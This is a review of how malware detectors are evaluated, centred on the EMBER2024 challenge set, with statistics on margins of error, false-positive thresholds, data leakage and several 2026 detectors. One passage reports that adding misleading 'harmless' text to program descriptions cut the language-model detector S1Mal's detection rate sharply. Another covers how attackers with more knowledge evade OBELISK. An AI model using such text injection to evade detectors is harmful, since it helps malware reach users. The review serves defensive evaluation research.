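Results by format are still worth reporting at the 1% FPR threshold, along with the actual FPR for each format. A detector that uses one threshold for all formats may flag 0.5% of benign Windows programs and 5% of benign Android apps, and a high TPR on Android would then mean little. Outside Windows, there are hardly enough files newer than the training data to report results by format. If 12% of the Android challenge files are newer, that is about 32 files, which gives a margin of error of 17 points.

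All these margins hold only if the files are independent. If the challenge files came in groups of four near-copies, the real margin would be twice as large. Basciano and colleagues accounted for this in their own test by repeatedly drawing whole malware families at random, instead of single files, and recalculating the ROC AUC each time. The same method works for a TPR, and files with no family name can be grouped by similar TLSH hashes instead.

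Comparing two detectors on the same files is more precise than their separate margins of error suggest, because only the files on which they disagree affect the difference between their TPRs. If they disagree on 10% of the challenge set, the margin of error on that difference is about 0.8 points, compared with 1.7 if each were tested on a different set of 6,315 files. This comparison requires both detectors' verdicts on every file, so researchers should publish their scores file by file.

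Joyce and colleagues suggest that the challenge set's difficulty lets researchers compare detectors quickly with little data. The bell-curve model partly supports this. An improvement that raises TPR on ordinary malware by 1.1 points would raise it on the challenge set by about 4 points, if it separated both kinds of malware from benign files by the same extra distance. Detecting that improvement would take about a third as many challenge files as ordinary ones. But the ordinary test set has 48 times as many malicious files, so it is the more sensitive test overall.

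Using the challenge set to choose between versions of a detector would tend to overstate the chosen version's detection rate. Suppose a researcher tries 20 versions that would each catch half of initially missed malware in the long run. If their errors were independent, luck alone would raise the best version's detection rate to about 54% on the 605 later files. In their main experiments, Basciano and colleagues avoided this by making every choice on development files, freezing the detectors and then running the test once.

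### No later detection scores so far

No study published between June 2025 and early December 2026 appears to report a new detector's score on the challenge set. The only figures are still those Joyce and colleagues published with the dataset.

Researchers use the dataset in other ways. Raff and Kapoor report results on challenge files for predicting dates, not for detecting malware. Košťál and Jureček used the released EMBER2024 detector to score altered malware. *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026) tracks changes within malware families using only ten of the 2,568 features. Basciano and colleagues cite EMBER2024's result on ordinary malware but ran their own tests on older datasets.

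One practical reason may be that most new detectors need more than feature vectors. S1Mal needs the complete program, and so do 29 of the 30 detectors in EXE-Bench. Testing such detectors on the challenge set requires access to the original files through VirusTotal.

### What researchers have tested instead

Five projects from 2026 give a good picture of current practice. Two of them, S1Mal and EXE-Bench, have come up already.

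S1Mal uses a "System One" model, a type introduced in September 2026 that reads a text and a question and returns a probability for each permitted answer. Software first takes a Windows program apart and writes a description of its structure, imports and reconstructed code. The model then answers 32 questions about the description, such as whether the program injects code into other programs. Boosted trees combine these answers with a score calculated from the model's internal representation of the description.

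Kurlandski, Berger and colleagues, in *Beyond Raw Bytes*, trained language models on the code of Windows programs, represented as raw bytes, machine instructions and reconstructed source code. Ponte and colleagues scored the detectors in EXE-Bench on accuracy, speed, and how well they handled drift and altered files.

Some of the same researchers built OBELISK, a three-stage detector described in *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System* (Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues, 2026). It checks a file against signatures, then classifies it with boosted trees, and runs it in an emulator only if that classification is uncertain. In *Phantomware*, Rullo (2026) tried to improve MalConv's detection of malware families with only five known files. His method creates artificial feature vectors that resemble possible future members of the family and retrains the network's last layer on them.

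| Project | Malware newer than the training data | Altered malware | Initially missed malware |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1Mal | yes, nine months of 2020 | altered descriptions, not files | no |
| Malware language models | yes, split by date | not among its three tasks | no |
| EXE-Bench | yes, dated 2019 to 2022 | yes, from 5,000 originals | no |
| OBELISK | yes, three months newer | yes, from 700 originals | no |
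| Phantomware | the ten newest files of each family | yes | no |

### False alarms in the newer tests

With its threshold set for an FPR of 1%, S1Mal caught 93.47% of the malware at an actual FPR of 1.45%. Basciano and colleagues also report that it caught 59.15% at an FPR of 0.1%, but that rate allows only six false alarms on their 6,126 benign test files. Their validation set, in which the 1% threshold depended on just 27 false alarms, was too small to set a threshold for 0.1%, so they read the second figure off the test set's ROC curve.

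S1Mal's good result at the main threshold may not come from its elaborate design. A much simpler detector, logistic regression on the output of a general-purpose text model, caught 93.62% of the malware at an FPR of 1.42%.

Rullo's results are hard to interpret because they don't compare the detectors at a common FPR. He trained MalConv 57 times, each time with a different family reduced to five training files, and tested it on that family's ten newest files. The network caught 510 of the 570 files, or 89%. It caught all ten in 34 families but only one of ten in a family called Vflooder. With Phantomware, it caught 558, or 98%, but the FPR rose from below 1% to between 1% and 8%. Lowering the original network's threshold would also have caught more malware and raised more false alarms, but Rullo doesn't report by how much. It is therefore unclear how much of the gain comes from the artificial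 vectors.

*Bytes to Threats* has a similar limitation. Its detector, MalwareFormer, was 98.35% accurate and missed only 1.42% of the malware, but its FPR was 1.94%, about 19 times the limit that Nguyen and colleagues set for products.

### Newer and unfamiliar malware

Basciano and colleagues trained S1Mal on files from October 2019 or earlier, then tested it on BODMAS malware from January to September 2020. The monthly TPR showed no clear decline. But S1Mal's language model dates from 2025, and its training text may have included public reports about these malware families, so the test doesn't fully simulate detecting unknown malware.

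S1Mal did much worse on malware from another source. On SOREL-20M files from 2017, its TPR fell to 54.75% at the same threshold. A simple detector that used facts from the program's description, without any language model, caught 66.46%, although its FPR was also higher (1.91%). Its ROC AUC was slightly higher too (0.9501 compared with 0.9453), whereas S1Mal had done better on BODMAS.

In EXE-Bench, boosted trees and MalConv both had an F1 of 0.99 on a random sample of files from the training period, but on files dated 2019 to 2022, the trees scored 0.78 and MalConv 0.52. Ponte and colleagues had to rely on compile timestamps because VirusTotal had only a third of the later files. They removed impossible dates, but Raff and Kapoor's results suggest that many of the rest could be wrong by years. The overall drop in F1 is therefore more certain than its timing. Without VirusTotal records from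 the first day, we also can't tell which of these files antivirus engines initially missed.

Duplicates in a dataset can also hide a detector's weaknesses. Kurlandski and colleagues found that 1.9 million malicious SOREL-20M files contained only 720,000 different versions of executable code, and that four versions accounted for 10% of the files. After removing duplicates, they retrained an existing raw-byte network. Its score for predicting malware behaviors fell from 0.678 to 0.322. Its ROC AUC for detection fell only from 0.998 to 0.996, but this means it ranked a benign file above a malicious one twice as often.

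Basciano and colleagues report that the new language models reached a ROC AUC of up to 0.996 for detection, no higher than the older network's after the cleaning. Kurlandski and colleagues had also removed packed files, reasoning that antivirus companies unpack files before analyzing them. That is reasonable for studying code, but it makes their result a poor guide to performance on the challenge set, which may include packed files that the engines failed to unpack.

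Ponte and colleagues tested OBELISK's signature stage on malware collected in April 2022, using signatures they downloaded in April 2025. Analysts may have written some of those signatures after seeing the same malware. The challenge set tests detectors on files that don't have signatures yet, as on the first day, when no product has that advantage. In the OBELISK test, almost half of the benign files came from 2024, two years after the malware.

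### Altered malware in the newer tests

To test S1Mal, Basciano and colleagues added misleading text to the descriptions of malicious programs, such as statements that the program was harmless. S1Mal's true positive rate fell from 89.5% to 52%. Because they edited the descriptions directly rather than the programs, the test measures how the model reacts to such text but not how often a working malicious file would evade detection.

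The OBELISK paper examines how an attacker's knowledge affects the whole system. It tests 700 malicious files altered under four assumptions, from an attacker who knows nothing about the detector to one who has copied its signatures and boosted trees. Attackers with more knowledge evaded it more successfully. Training the later stages only on files that the earlier stages couldn't classify can save time, and it barely affected ordinary detection. But it made the system easier to evade, which an ordinary test would not have revealed.

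None of this predicts a score on the challenge set. S1Mal's results on BODMAS and SOREL-20M differ by almost 40 percentage points at the same threshold, so even a large, careful test on one collection can be a poor guide to results on another.

### Building a newer challenge set

A public test set becomes less useful with time. Joyce and colleagues expected EMBER2024 to become outdated, and by December 2026 its newest files were two years old. Anyone can look up the hashes of the challenge files, and at least five engines detect each of them. Training data collected in 2025 or 2026 may include the challenge files themselves, or close relatives that engines now recognize. A detector trained on that data could score well on malware that it would have missed on the first day. Anyone who reports a score should give the date of the newest training file and check the training data for the challenge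 files' 6,315 hashes.

Language models add a less visible risk, because their training text may include reports that describe this malware. Repeated use of the challenge set is also a problem, even if no team tunes its detector on it, because researchers will tend to adopt methods that did well on it in earlier papers, some of them by chance.

Joyce and colleagues released code for most of the steps in building a replacement challenge set. It retrieves VirusTotal reports, labels the files, calculates TLSH hashes, selects files without near-duplicates and downloads them. The researcher still has to query VirusTotal twice about each file, on its first day and about three months later.

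All this requires large-scale access to VirusTotal's API. EMBER2024 contains more than 250 benign files for every challenge file, and each benign file needed a second scan to confirm that no engine detected it. This access is expensive to license, and Raff and Kapoor note that VirusTotal's reports are not available to all researchers.

A team could save requests by following only the files with no detections in their first report. Those that engines detect later would form the challenge set, and those that stay undetected would supply the benign files. The benign files might be too easy to classify, because the team would have excluded any that an engine flagged by mistake in the first report.

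Even with a license, some files may be missing. An attempt to download the labeled files of the first EMBER dataset for EXE-Bench retrieved all but eight of the 400,000 malicious files but only 349,994 of the 400,000 benign ones. A team that downloads EMBER2024's files for a raw-byte detector may also be unable to get some of the benign files, and would then have to rerun the baseline on the files it has.

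The fairest test would use a detector frozen before collection began, because it could not have been trained on the new files or adjusted to suit them. At EMBER2024's rate of about 99 challenge files a week, 11 weeks would yield about 1,090 files, enough for a margin of error of three percentage points. The last labels would be ready three months after collection ended.
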